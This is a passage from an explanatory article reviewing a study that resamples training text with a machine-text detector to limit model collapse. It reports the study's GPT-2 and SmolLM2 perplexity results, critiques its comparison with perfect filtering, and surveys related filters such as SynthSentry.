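3. **Turn the scores into weights.** Each text gets a weight proportional to (1 − q)^b, where b is about 7.5.
4. **Resample.** They draw 1.5 times as many texts as the pool contains, with replacement and in proportion to the weights. No text may appear more than ten times.

The exponent b makes the selection very strict. Drayson and colleagues introduced it because the detector tended to label too much text as machine-generated. The detector classified texts most accurately with a cut-off of q = 0.867, and they calculated b from that value:

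b = 1 + 0.867 / (1 − 0.867)

But a text at this cut-off gets less than a millionth of the weight of one with q = 0.1. The method therefore works much like a filter that keeps and repeats only the texts the detector scores as most clearly human.

Drayson and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia articles with GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million parameters), a compact model from Hugging Face. In each of nine rounds, the latest model generated continuations of human-written openings. The researchers added these to the human text and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model for one pass over the combined text.

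The table shows *perplexity* after nine rounds with equal amounts of human and synthetic text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Top-k generation chooses each token from the 50 most likely ones, pure sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and a reduced temperature favours likely tokens.

| Model | Text generation | Perplexity compared with pooled training |
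|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | top-k | 4.5% lower |
| GPT-2 | pure sampling | 25.7% lower |
| SmolLM2 | top-k | 2.5% lower |
| SmolLM2 | reduced temperature | 1.5% lower |

The 25.7% improvement is surprising because the same model and generation method gave only 7.4% with half as much human text in the pool, where pooling should do more harm.

A harder test used half of the human text and twice as much synthetic text, drawn from the latest model and its predecessors. GPT-2's perplexity started at about 29.2. After nine rounds with top-k generation, it had worsened to 31.3 with pooled training, but only to 29.5 when the training text was sampled with the detector.

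### Did the detector beat perfect filtering?

Drayson and colleagues also compared their method with an "Oracle" that removes all synthetic text before training. When the data contained equal amounts of human and synthetic text, their method did better than the Oracle for both models. They take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is valuable.

The comparison gave their method much more training. If there are N human texts and N synthetic ones, the pool contains 2N texts and the method draws 3N. Every model trains for one pass, so the amounts are:

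- N texts for the Oracle
- 2N for pooled training
- 3N for the detector method.

If nearly all the draws were human texts, the model trained on each human text about three times, while the Oracle's model trained on each once. The extra passes could explain the advantage even if the synthetic text did not help. A fair test would also draw 3N texts for the Oracle, but Drayson and colleagues do not mention one.

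Extra training may not be the whole explanation. When human text made up only a third of the pool, the method drew 4.5 times as many texts as the Oracle used, yet Drayson and colleagues claim an advantage over the Oracle only for the equal mix. But repeating a small set too many times can cause overfitting, so these results do not settle the question. The difference in training is smaller in the comparison with pooling, where the method got 1.5 times as much.

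The detector also had a fairly easy task. Small models generated the synthetic text, and under pooled training the text became easier to detect as it grew less like human writing. A detector would probably miss more text from a stronger model, though that text might also do less harm.

### Tests at larger scale

Drayson and colleagues only fine-tuned existing models and acknowledge that the results may not apply to larger models or to training from scratch. No larger test of their sampling method appears to have been published by December 2026.

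Recent work proposes other filters but does not test them at that scale. *No Model Required* (2026) proposes filtering text by its entropy rate, a measure of unpredictability, without using a language model. It argues that scores from a language model take a lot of computation and change whenever the model changes.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) screens whole collections instead of single documents, so that errors on individual documents average out. It compares each collection with text from before language models were common, using three measures: variety of vocabulary, loss of rare phrases, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. The resulting score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, even when that text came from a held-out family of models.

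However, they found no loss of accuracy when they fine-tuned a model on contaminated text, so their experiment could not show whether removing synthetic text helps. They also found that removing more text than was actually synthetic risks doing harm, and a developer who does not know the synthetic share could easily remove too much.
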